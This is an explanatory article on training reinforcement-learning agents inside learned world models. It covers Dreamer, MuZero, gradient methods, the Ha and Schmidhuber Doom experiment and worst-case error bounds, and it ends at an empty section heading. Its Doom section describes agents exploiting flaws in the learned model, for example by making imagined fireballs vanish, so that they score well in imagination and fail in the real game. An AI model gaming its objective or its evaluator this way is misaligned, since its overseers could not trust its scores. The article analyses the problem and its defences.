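# Can an AI trained entirely by gradient methods inside a learned world model make reliable decisions?

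## What training inside a learned world model means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This usually takes a very large number of trials. Real trials are slow and expensive, and some are dangerous, since a half-trained robot can injure someone. Training inside a learned world model reduces the need for real trials. Engineers record some real experience, train a neural network on the recordings to predict what follows an action, and then let the agent practise on the network's predictions.

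That predicting network is the learned world model. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow and a broad use of the term. In reinforcement learning, it means a learned function that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action, together with a predictor of reward. Elsewhere in AI, people use it for any general-purpose simulator of the world. Training an agent requires only the narrow kind.

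An agent's policy turns what it observes into actions. Running a policy inside a learned world model produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of actions and predicted outcomes. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, define training in imagination as improving a policy on such rollouts without contact with the real environment during the updates. One learned model supplies the predictions and another supplies the scores. The agent will eventually act in the real world, but everything it practised on came from networks that are only approximately right.

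### The parts of the agent

Besides the world model and the policy, the agent needs two learned functions. A reward model scores how well a real or imagined outcome meets the goal. A value function, which many papers call a critic, estimates the total future reward from a given situation.

It is less obvious why anyone would need the value function. Imagined rollouts are short, partly because prediction errors accumulate with each step, and a policy that looked only at the rewards inside a short rollout would ignore everything that comes later. The value function stands in for the missing part. For a rollout of three steps, the estimated return is

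r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V

where r₁ to r₃ are the predicted rewards and V is the value function's estimate at the last predicted situation. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Training can depend heavily on the value function, V. Dreamer is a widely used family of agents that train in imagination. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied its third version to more than 150 tasks with one configuration in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The imagined rollouts last 16 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.997. The effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead an agent's decisions take into account, is 1/(1−γ), or about 333 steps here. If rewards arrived evenly over time, the 16 predicted steps would carry about 5% of the total weight, and V would have to supply the other 95%. V is also learned largely from imagined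 rollouts, so it can inherit the world model's mistakes.

Training without a value function can weaken a controller in ways that ordinary tests may miss. In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) used 32-step rollouts to train a controller that makes a humanoid robot follow recorded human movements. Without a value function, the controller could reach a similar score in undisturbed conditions, but it did worse when something disturbed the robot, because the rewards for regaining balance can come after the 32nd step.

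### The training loop

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, the paper that introduced Dreamer, set out a loop that many later systems follow in outline:

1. Record experience. The agent begins with random actions, and the software stores every observation, action and reward.
2. Fit the world model. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recordings. Dreamer's network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state instead of the next image, which is far cheaper.
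3. Generate imagined rollouts. Each one starts from a situation in the recordings. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy picks its next action from that prediction.
4. Score the rollouts with the reward model and the value function.
5. Update the policy and the value function, holding the world model fixed.
6. Test the new policy in the real environment, add what happens to the recordings, and return to step 2.

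Practice inside a learned world model takes little compute. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) ran 2,500 imagined rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor to train the second version of Dreamer.

In step 3 the policy trains on situations that its own actions brought about. This is called on-policy training, and it is the main difference from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. A cloned driving policy may drift closer to the kerb than any car in its training recordings, so it has had no examples of how to recover. A driving policy trained inside a world model can drift, hit the predicted kerb and learn from that, provided the model predicts kerbs correctly.

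That proviso matters because the imagined data follow the current policy, so errors compound along whatever trajectories the policy chooses (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a 2026 survey of video models). A world model that isn't updated fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. Step 6 helps by adding recordings from those states. It also provides the only evidence about real performance, since a policy can score highly in imagination by exploiting errors in the model. In *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), some policies trained for a video game scored almost perfectly in the learned model and failed in the game itself.

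Some systems go through the loop only once. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. Their policy starts as a behaviour clone, and a frozen copy of the clone then discourages large departures from recorded behaviour. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) also starts from a behaviour clone, in the Atari game Boxing, before training in imagination. Without new recordings, any error in the world model remains until the final test.

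Repeatedly collecting recordings, training the world model on them and training the policy inside it can get stuck. If the policy settles on one action while the world model is still poor, the recordings contain nothing about the alternatives. The model then never learns that one of them was better, so the policy never changes. Schmidhuber described this problem in 1990 in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, called it deadlock, and proposed adding learned randomness to the actions as a remedy.

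### Three gradient routes to a better policy

Step 5 contains most of the mathematics. A policy network has adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each parameter changes, so moving the parameters a little way along the gradient raises the score. Ha and Schmidhuber instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of a controller and keeps the better ones, but they describe it as suited to at most a few thousand parameters. Larger policies generally need gradients, and there are three common ways to get them.

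One way to train the policy is to backpropagate through the world model. Because the model is a neural network, calculus gives the effect of a change in the policy on the action, then on the predicted outcome, and then on the predicted reward. Suppose that raising a parameter by one unit raises a motor command by 2 units, that the world model predicts each unit of command will bring a robot's hand 0.5 cm closer to a cup, and that the reward model gives 3 points per centimetre. The gradient is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, so training raises the parameter. If each unit of command actually moves the hand 0.5 cm away from the cup, the real gradient is −3 and the update lowers the real reward. Over a longer rollout, the calculation runs backwards through every predicted step.

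Hafner and colleagues trained the first Dreamer this way, and SuperMimic shows how efficient the method has become. After three hours on one graphics processor, its controller passed the score of SONIC, which took seven days on 128 processors and used no world model. On a benchmark of 129,514 motions, SuperMimic's controller failed on 25 and SONIC failed on 179. The processors and training data differed, but Liao and colleagues calculate that those differences cannot account for the gap in computing time. When they compared training methods inside the same world model, backpropagation needed about 64 times fewer imagined steps to match the best result of PPO, a standard algorithm that treats the model as a black box. However, backpropagation requires the model to be roughly right about how its predictions change when the action changes, as well as about the predictions themselves.

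The second route, REINFORCE, does not need these slopes. It samples actions from the policy and raises the probability of those that scored well. The update for each sampled action is its return multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability.

In a simple example of a single step, a policy has two actions and one parameter, θ, and chooses the first action with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, each action has probability 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The model predicts a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The algorithm samples an action and multiplies its gradient by its predicted reward, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 × 0 = 0 for the second. The average of these, 0.25, is the gradient of the expected predicted reward. A step of size 1 raises θ to 0.25 and the probability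 of the first action to about 0.56.

If the model has the rewards reversed, so that the first action really earns 0 and the second earns 1, the update is the same. The policy's probability of choosing the first action still rises to 0.56. Its predicted reward rises from 0.5 to 0.56, but its real expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

Timor and colleagues prove that random reward errors that average out to zero leave the REINFORCE gradient correct on average, and that more rollouts reduce the noise these errors add. But a systematic reward error can bias the gradient, and more rollouts don't remove that bias.

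Even with correct rewards, REINFORCE gives noisy gradient estimates. In the example, a single sample gives 0.5 or 0, while the true value is 0.25. The usual remedy is to subtract the value function's estimate from the return. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this step in its account of Dreamer. Here the value estimate is 0.5, so the first action scores 0.5 and the second −0.5, and either sample gives exactly 0.25.

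Which of these two routes works better seems to depend on the task. The second Dreamer could use either, and Hafner and colleagues found that REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari games, where actions are button presses, and backpropagation did for moving simulated bodies. They describe REINFORCE as unbiased and their version of backpropagation as biased but less noisy. "Unbiased" here means correct on average for the reward that the model predicts, which may differ from the real reward.

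The third route is to copy a planner. When a decision is needed, a planner simulates many possible action sequences in the world model and compares their predicted returns. This takes computation at every move, so it makes sense to train a policy network to reproduce the planner's choices. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. This search produces a probability for each action, and training moves the network's probabilities towards those. In the two-action example, if the search gave the first action a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the matching objective would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a step of size 1 would raise the policy's probability of that action from 0.5 to about 0.60.

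MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules of the games built in, but its learned model is less general than that result might suggest. *What model does MuZero learn?*, a 2023 analysis, compared searches guided by the policy with searches that weren't. Without that guidance, search in the learned model failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout. This is probably because the model is more accurate for the actions the policy already favours, which make up most of the recordings.

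Errors can also pass from the planner to the policy and back. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, describe this loop in a family of robot controllers. The planner's choices become training data for the value function, which then ranks the planner's next candidate plans, some of which come from the policy. Their method, PL-MPC, lowers a plan's score when several separately trained value functions disagree about the value of the state where it ends. It also gives more weight to copying the planner's actions from episodes that earned high returns in the training environment.

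### Early history

Most of these ideas were in print by the early 1990s. In Schmidhuber's 1990 design, a control network learned from gradients that ran back through a learned model network. That same year, Thrun, Möller and Linden's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* improved individual plans by gradient descent through a chain of learned models. Sutton also presented Dyna in 1990, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna used tables instead of neural networks and applied one update rule to both real and hypothetical experience. In a small maze, with 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip, much sooner than trial and error alone. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach with modern networks in 2018. MuZero, a preprint in 2019 and a *Nature* paper in 2020, then reached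 superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi by planning in a learned model.

### What counts as a good decision

A decision is good if its real result serves the goal people intended. A reliable policy makes good decisions in rare situations as well as common ones. A sensible choice can turn out badly by chance, so a fair test measures many real outcomes. Predicted reward is not a substitute for any of these outcomes.

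Averages can hide unreliable behavior. On one hard balancing task for a simulated humanoid, PL-MPC raised the average return from 98 to 387, but the standard deviation across training runs was 255, so a single run could have produced a very good controller or a poor one. SuperMimic had 25 failures in 129,514 motions, or about 0.02%. Those failures would hardly change an average score, but they may matter more than the average to a person standing beside the robot.

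A policy can perform poorly because the world model's predictions were wrong. If the model underestimates braking distance, a driving policy trained in it will learn to brake too late, however well the reward expresses what people want. Engineers can look for this fault by running the same actions in the model and in reality and comparing the results. The natural remedy is to train the world model on recordings of situations where the two differ.

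The goal can also be wrong even if all the model's predictions are correct. Liao and colleagues took their reward formula from an earlier system but left out its penalty for self-collision, so the robot loses no points when its arm brushes against its body unless the contact also disturbs the movement. That may be a sensible simplification for following motions, but the formula doesn't account for wear on the robot, which an owner may care about, and more data about physics won't correct that omission. There is a separate dispute about whether people should fix the goal in advance or leave it open to continuing human judgement.

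A policy can also behave differently in new situations, even when the goal has not changed and the model was accurate where the policy was trained. Sutton blocked the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. One of his three systems received almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps, while the other two needed about 800 steps to find the new route. A new situation does not always make a policy fail. Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to fit a wrench around a nut, using one size of object, and then ran it on a physical robot arm with that size and two others. It succeeded more often than the method it builds on at all three sizes.

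In practice these faults overlap, because a new situation is often one the recordings do not cover, and the world model is likely to be wrong there too.

### Where hand-specified parts can remain

Developers may describe a system as trained entirely by gradient methods when only its policy was trained that way. Hand-specified parts, meaning anything a person wrote rather than trained, can remain in several places around the policy or inside it.

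A programmer may have written part of the policy by hand, such as a driving rule that overrides the network or a fixed order of subtasks. Hand-written parts are less visible when they are in the simulator. SuperMimic's world model learned from MuJoCo, a hand-written physics simulator, so it is a learned copy of rules that people programmed. The researchers also chose which physical properties to vary during training, including friction and the position of the torso's centre of mass. Testing in MuJoCo takes the policy outside the learned model but not into the real world, which is why the trials on a physical Unitree G1 robot matter. Schmidhuber noted in 1990 that the world model could be written as equations instead of learned, and a hand-written model gave the best results in one of his pole-balancing experiments.

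The reward is the part of the system that people most often define with a hand-written formula. Schmidhuber gave his controller "pain" and "pleasure" inputs with fixed target levels, and Ha and Schmidhuber scored their game-playing agent by how long it survived. Even when the reward model is learned, people still decide which outcomes to label and how. In Dreamer 4, the tasks and rewards come with the dataset.

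Choosing the data is a way of specifying behaviour. Liao and colleagues trained on about 265 hours of recorded human motion, and whoever assembled the collection decided which movements the robot would practise. The policy gets no practice at a movement that is missing from the recordings, so nobody has to write a rule against it.

Finally, engineers can impose limits during use, such as a cap on speed or a check that blocks certain actions. The deployed system is then not wholly learned, even if the policy is. These limits can prevent accidents, but they can also hide how often the policy would have caused one, so a test of the policy has to count how often they take effect.

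## An agent trained in a learned copy of Doom

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom, and it then did well in the game itself. Other agents from the same experiment scored well in the imitation by behaving in ways that were useless in the game. Researchers still cite the experiment as an example of this problem, which is called model exploitation.

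The task takes place in a single room, where monsters along the far wall throw fireballs and the player can move left, move right or stay put. An episode ends when the player dies or after 2,100 time steps (about 60 seconds). The score is the number of steps survived, and an agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 consecutive episodes. A player that moves at random lasts about 210 steps.

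### The compressor, the predictor and the controller

The first of the agent's three parts is an image compressor. Each frame of the game, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, contains 12,288 numbers. The compressor reduces these to 64 numbers, from which a decoder rebuilds an approximate picture. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt picture resembles the original.

The predictor is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. It takes the 64 numbers for the current frame, the player's action and its own memory, and produces a probability distribution for each of the next frame's 64 numbers. Each distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, which can keep different outcomes separate, such as a monster firing or not firing. A single bell curve would have to average them. The predictor also estimates the probability that the player dies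 in the next frame.

The compressor and the predictor form the learned world model, which has about 6.1 million parameters. During practice the predictor runs on its own output, so the software doesn't need to draw pictures.

The controller, which is the agent's policy, is tiny by comparison, with only 1,088 weights. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers for the frame and the 1,024 numbers in the predictor's memory by a weight, then adds up the results. The software squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1 and divides that range into thirds, one for each action.

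### Training the agent

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of a player moving at random. They trained the compressor on the images and then the predictor on the compressed recordings, both by gradient descent.

Ha and Schmidhuber found the controller with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. In each generation, the algorithm draws 64 candidate controllers from a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. Each candidate's score is its average survival time over 16 imagined episodes. The algorithm then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that scored best. It never calculates how a small change in a weight would affect the score, so gradient methods trained only the world model in this experiment. In later agents such as Dreamer 4, the policy also learns by gradients. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that backpropagation through their world model might train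 the controller too, but did not try it.

The Doom experiment needed only modest computing power, even by 2018 standards. According to *world models experiments* (2018), Ha's instructions for repeating the work, the whole experiment takes under 24 hours on one graphics processor and one 64-core machine. Evolution takes four or five of those hours to reach decent results.

The best controller survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, or about 31 seconds, well above the required 750 steps and the 820 achieved by the leading entry on the public leaderboard. The controller was never trained in the real game. From recordings of random play, the predictor had learned to stop the player at the walls, move several fireballs along their paths at once and recognise a fatal hit. It did not keep the number of monsters consistent, but the controller still performed well in the real game.

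### Monsters that never fired

In their first attempts, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the agent had found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing in some imagined episodes. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that made it disappear, which no movement can do in the real game.

The trick was possible because the predictor bases the monsters' behaviour on a memory that the player's actions also change. Some sequences of movements evidently put the memory into a state where the predicted chance of a fireball appearing was almost zero. Random play would rarely have produced those sequences, so the recordings could do little to correct the error. An imagined episode could also run to 2,100 steps, but the recordings contained very few long episodes because the random player usually died within a few hundred steps.

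The trick was easier to find because the controller reads the predictor's entire memory. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, compares this to seeing a game engine's internal state instead of just the screen. An evolution strategy that favours whatever survives longest will produce a controller that uses this information to control the monsters if that is easier than dodging. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

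Nothing inside the model could reveal the mistake. The predictor determines both whether a fireball appears and whether the player dies, and the score only counts steps until death. An agent that dodges every fireball for 2,100 steps scores 2,100, and so does an agent that stops the fireballs from appearing. Running more imagined episodes would only give a more precise average of the same misleading score. Testing the predictor on recordings not used in training would probably miss the error too, since those recordings also come from random play. A person watching the decoded pictures could notice that the monsters had stopped firing, but only if they already knew how Doom monsters behave.

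Model exploitation is still a problem. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with a learned model, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

### Randomness as a defence

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game less predictable. The software draws each next frame at random from the predictor's probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Eck had used this setting in a network that draws sketches (*A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, 2017). The temperature affects both the choice among the bell curves and the width of each curve. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the predictor's probabilities unchanged. Near 0, it always picks the most likely outcome, and above 1, unlikely outcomes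 become more common.

As a simplified example, suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, so the odds against firing are 9 to 1. The temperature τ changes these odds to 9^(1/τ) to 1. At τ = 0.5 they are 81 to 1, and the monster fires about 1.2% of the time. At τ = 0.1 they are about 3.5 billion to 1, so in practice it never fires. At τ = 1.15 the chance of firing rises from 10% to about 13%.

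Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and ran each agent for 100 episodes in the real game. The ± figures show how much individual episodes varied.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | −1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | −1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | −277 |
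| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | +174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | +21 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures score very well in the model but do no better than random movement in the game. At 0.10, the monsters in the model failed to fire whatever the agent did, because the predictor could not switch from the likely outcome to the rarer one in which a fireball forms. This was a cruder failure than the trick with the vanishing fireballs. Almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100 at this temperature, so evolution did not favor controllers that could dodge.

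Higher temperatures bring the fireballs back and probably also make tricks less dependable. A trick works only while the predictor's memory stays in an unusual state, and random variation in every frame tends to push it out of that state. Fireballs then appear and kill an agent that has never learned to dodge. Dodging still works when the fireballs are less predictable, so an agent that dodges can score better over 16 episodes than one that relies on a trick.

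Too much randomness makes training less effective. Fireballs move erratically, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Survival then depends more on luck, so scores are a less reliable guide to which controllers are good. At a temperature of 1.30, the average score in the real game dropped to 753, just above the required 750. However, that agent's scores varied much less, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid very early deaths might reasonably prefer it to the agent with the highest average.

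Researchers could not use the scores in the model to choose the temperature. Those scores fall with each increase in temperature, so a researcher who relied on them would have picked 0.10, the setting with the lowest real score. Although the controllers learned without any contact with the real game, only tests in that game showed that 1.15 was the best of the five settings.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have partly succeeded. Zac Wellmer's reimplementation of Ha and Schmidhuber's system averaged 849 steps in the real game at a temperature of 1, close to the original 868. Inside the learned model, however, it averaged 1,465 steps, well above the original 1,145. Wellmer and Kwok (2021) report in *Dropout's Dream Land* that they could not reproduce the benefit of higher temperatures.

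Wellmer and Kwok's own defence uses a different kind of randomness, called dropout. At every imagined step, the software switches off a small random selection of the predictor's connections, so the controller practises against a slightly different predictor each time. This raised the average score in the real game from 849 to 933 over 1,000 episodes. The predictor was no more accurate on held-out recordings than one trained without dropout, so the gain seems to come from the variety. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that a flaw in one version of the predictor is hard to exploit if the next version doesn't share it.

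The results depended heavily on how dropout was applied. Keeping the same units switched off for a whole episode gave an average score of 786 in the real game, below the result with no dropout. Applying dropout to a predictor trained without it lowered the average to 339, because the predictions no longer described the same task.

### Parts specified by hand

Nobody wrote a rule for dodging fireballs, and no safety check overrode the controller during the tests. Ha and Schmidhuber did choose the goal, survival time, because the Doom scenario came without an explicit reward. Survival time fits the purpose of the game well, so the experiment is a fairly clean example of failure caused by wrong predictions rather than a badly chosen goal.

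They also wrote the rule that ends an imagined episode. The player dies only if the predicted probability of death is above 50%. They found this more stable than drawing the outcome at random, but an agent could exploit it by staying in situations with a predicted 40% chance of death at every step. That agent would never die in the model. If those predictions were right, it would last two or three steps on average in the game.

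The researchers also chose by hand to divide the controller's output into thirds, to use random play for the recordings, and what temperature to use. In the code that Ha released, a file fixes the temperature at 1.25, and *world models experiments* gives an expected average of more than 900 steps in the real game.

The real game is also a program that people wrote, and it behaves far more regularly than a street or a hospital ward.

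### Limits of the result

Ha and Schmidhuber's paper also describes a car-racing agent, whose average score of 906 passed the required 900. This is only weak evidence for training in imagination, because the controller practised in the actual game and used the world model only to process what it saw. A reproduction scored 860 with a trained predictor and 870 with a predictor left at its random starting values. The controller apparently needed some memory of recent frames, for example to judge the car's speed, but hardly needed the predictions.

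Wellmer and Kwok trained a racing controller entirely inside a learned model, and it averaged 388 in the actual game. Adding dropout raised the average to 610. They used different recordings from the original, so the comparison with its score of 906 is rough, but training inside a learned model did not work as well for racing as it had for the Doom room.

Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledged that their compressor can preserve the wrong details because it learns without any information about the task. In Doom it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, and in the racing game it lost road tiles that mattered for the score. They also doubted that such a small predictor could store everything in a more complicated world, since neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new things.

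The greatest concern *World Models* raises about harder tasks is that random play would leave gaps in the recordings. Random play was enough for one room, but in a larger world an agent can reach many places only after it has learned how to get there. The paper proposes alternating between acting in the real environment and retraining the world model on what happened, as Dreamer's training loop later did. It also suggests rewarding the agent for reaching real situations that the model predicts badly, so that it collects the recordings the model most needs.

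They did not test this procedure in 2018, although later work on robot arms has retrained world models on new experience. In the Doom room, the procedure would have sent the agent with the fireball trick into the real game, where the monsters would have fired at it. Training on those episodes should make the predictor less likely to repeat that mistake. The next controller could still find another mistake, so one round of retraining may not be enough.

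## How much model error a decision can bear

An agent that picks the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick one whose result the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are each actually worth 50 points, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate for a randomly chosen plan averages 50. The highest estimate among 10 plans averages about 65, and the highest among all 1,000 about 82, but the agent gets 50 points whichever plan it picks. The larger search leads to a larger overestimate because it has more errors to select from, even though each estimate is just as accurate.

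Real plans differ in value, so searching does help, though less than the scores suggest. If the real values also vary around 50, with a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a predicted value of about 86 and a real value of about 57. A perfect model would have found one worth about 66. These figures don't apply directly to training a policy in imagination, which doesn't compare independent plans, but the tendency to choose overestimated options does. Every update favours behaviour with a higher predicted score, which is how the Doom agent learned to keep the monsters from firing.

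The errors in this example are fixed, so estimating the same plan again gives the same wrong number. Errors drawn anew for each rollout would do much less harm. Averaging 100 rollouts per plan would then cut the standard deviation from 10 to 1, and the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans would have an estimated value of only about 53. For the same reason, more rollouts average out random reward noise but not a systematic bias, as Timor and colleagues proved for REINFORCE.

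Only the gradient of the total bias remains in their formula, so the damage depends on how the bias changes when the policy changes. A reward model that scores every step of a fixed-length rollout 2 points too high does no harm, because every policy gains the same amount. A reward model that adds 2 points only when a car runs close to the kerb trains the policy to drive close to the kerb.

### Worst-case bounds

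The simulation lemma, a classic result that Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can differ from its real value. If the model's rewards and next-step predictions are nearly right in every situation, any policy will earn nearly the same in the model as in reality. The possible gap grows in proportion to the effective horizon for reward errors and roughly with the square of the horizon for prediction errors. Prediction errors have this larger effect because one can happen at any step and put the rollout on the wrong path for all the remaining steps.

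Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the original bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. The usual proof adds new error at every step, even for imagined paths that have already diverged from the real ones. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the imagined and real paths still overlap, which gives the tightest possible bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and a model that puts 2% of the probability on the wrong next situations, the original lemma allows a value gap of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr's bound is about 66. If the model's error is 0.1%, their bound falls to about 9.

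An agent that chooses its policy in the model can lose up to twice the gap. The model's score for the policy that looks best may be 9 points too high, and its score for the policy that really is best may be 9 points too low, so the agent can lose up to 18 points by choosing the first over the second. This bound already accounts for the agent selecting the policy with the highest model score, because the lemma holds for every policy at once. However, the formula uses the model's largest error in any situation, including situations that the recordings never contain, so a low average error on held-out recordings is not enough to establish the bound.

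Timor and colleagues derived a related bound, their Lemma 1, for continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. It separates the error of the learned reward model from that of the learned dynamics, meaning the part that predicts the next state:

|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

- J(π, M) is the total discounted reward of policy π in the real environment M, and J(π, M̂) is its total in the learned model M̂.
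- γ is the discount factor.
- ε_rew is the reward model's largest error for any state and action.
- ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the actual one.
- L_f, L_r and L_π are Lipschitz constants. They limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change for each unit of change in their inputs.

The bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1. If the imagined state is off by one unit, the policy's action can be off by up to L_π units, and together these errors can put the next state off by up to L_f(1 + L_π) units. Multiplying by γ accounts for the lower weight of later rewards. If the product is below 1, the discounted effects of an early error shrink with each step and add up to a finite total.

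With γ = 0.9, L_r = L_π = 1 and L_f = 0.5, the product is 0.9, and the bound multiplies each unit of dynamics error by 180. Halving L_f to 0.25 lowers that multiplier to about 33. The multiplier for reward error is 10 in both cases. A learned representation in which nearby states lead to nearby outcomes therefore tightens the bound, provided it doesn't make the predictions worse.

Many real tasks probably fail the condition. At Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, L_f(1 + L_π) has to stay below about 1.003, which allows almost no growth in the differences between states. A small difference in where a walking robot's foot lands can decide whether the robot falls. The formula also treats every reaction by the policy as amplifying errors, although a steering correction usually reduces them. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

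The bound held in all 525 tested combinations of environment, policy and imperfect model, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap. Dividing it by 65 would not give a safe estimate, because in the closest case the actual gap was 99.95% of the bound. Someone with a new model can't tell from the formula whether the bound is loose or close to the actual gap.

More data also reduces the two kinds of error at different rates. In a synthetic environment, ten times as many samples cut the reward model's squared error by nearly 90%, but the dynamics model's by only about 20%. The reward model had to predict a single number, while the dynamics model had to predict a whole state. The rates depend on the networks and the environment, but the result suggests that errors in predicted states will often be harder to reduce than errors in scores, at least where people can supply correct scores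 to learn from.

### Reversed rankings

A decision depends on how the options compare, so a model can have large errors and still support good decisions. If it scores every policy exactly 20 points too high, the best policy still ranks first. But if the true values of two policies are 51 and 50, an error of one point on each, in opposite directions, can reverse their order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A earns more than B in reality but B earns more than A in the model. A model can meet this definition even if training never reaches B.

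The paper proves that a rich set of policies always contains a reversal unless the predicted and real values rank all policies identically, or one of them is the same for every policy. For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by a small unit adds 3 to the real value and 2 to the predicted value, and raising the second by the same unit adds 1 to the real value and 2 to the predicted value. Raising the first by one unit and lowering the second by two then changes the real value by 3 − 2 = 1 and the predicted value by 2 − 4 = −2. The policies before and after this change form a reversal because the real value rises while the predicted value falls.

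Such a step exists wherever the real and predicted gradients point in different directions. Avoiding one requires the gradients to point the same way at every policy, and the paper proves that the model's ranking is then entirely correct. A set is "rich" if it includes some policy together with all the slight changes to its action probabilities. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not remove the reversals.

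A narrower set of policies may contain no reversal, but this is not guaranteed. The paper's three-state example has one even among policies with a single adjustable number, so being smaller than the simulator is not enough to show that a policy won't exploit the simulator's errors. The proofs also assume finite numbers of states and actions, so they don't cover most robots.

The theorem does not imply that training will produce a harmful reversal. In the two-parameter example, training in the model would raise both parameters equally, since each adds 2 per unit to the predicted value. Raising both by one unit adds 3 + 1 = 4 to the real value, so the policy improves even though a reversed pair exists. The theorem also does not imply that a reversal is large, and the difference could be a thousandth of a point, too small to notice.

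To deal with size, the paper sets a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next situations, for any state and action. With correct rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal above the tolerance can occur as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

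H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The paper calls this the safe horizon and derives it from Lobel and Parr's bound. It is often more useful to fix the horizon, h, and solve for the error it allows, which gives δ = ε / [(h − 1)(h − ε)]. For h = 10 and ε = 0.5, δ is 0.5 / (9 × 9.5), or about 0.006. For h = 100 and ε = 5, δ is 5 / (99 × 95), or about 0.0005. The last row applies the same formula to Dreamer's horizon.

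| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Tolerated reversal | Largest allowed error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.0058 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.00053 |
| 333 | 333 | 16.7 | 0.00016 |

The tolerance is 5% of the largest possible return in each row, yet a tenfold longer horizon requires the model to be about eleven times more accurate. An error of 0.0005 is very small for a learned model. Suppose an event such as a child running into the road has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening at some step. Leaving that event out of the model is enough to produce nearly the maximum error allowed at a horizon of 100.

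The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee. Beyond it, a reversal can exceed the tolerance in some environment, and the paper constructs an example with two states. In a particular robot or game, reversals may stay within the tolerance well past that horizon. Measuring the largest error over all states and actions is rarely possible, so the formula is more useful for seeing how quickly the required accuracy grows than for certifying a model.

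### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

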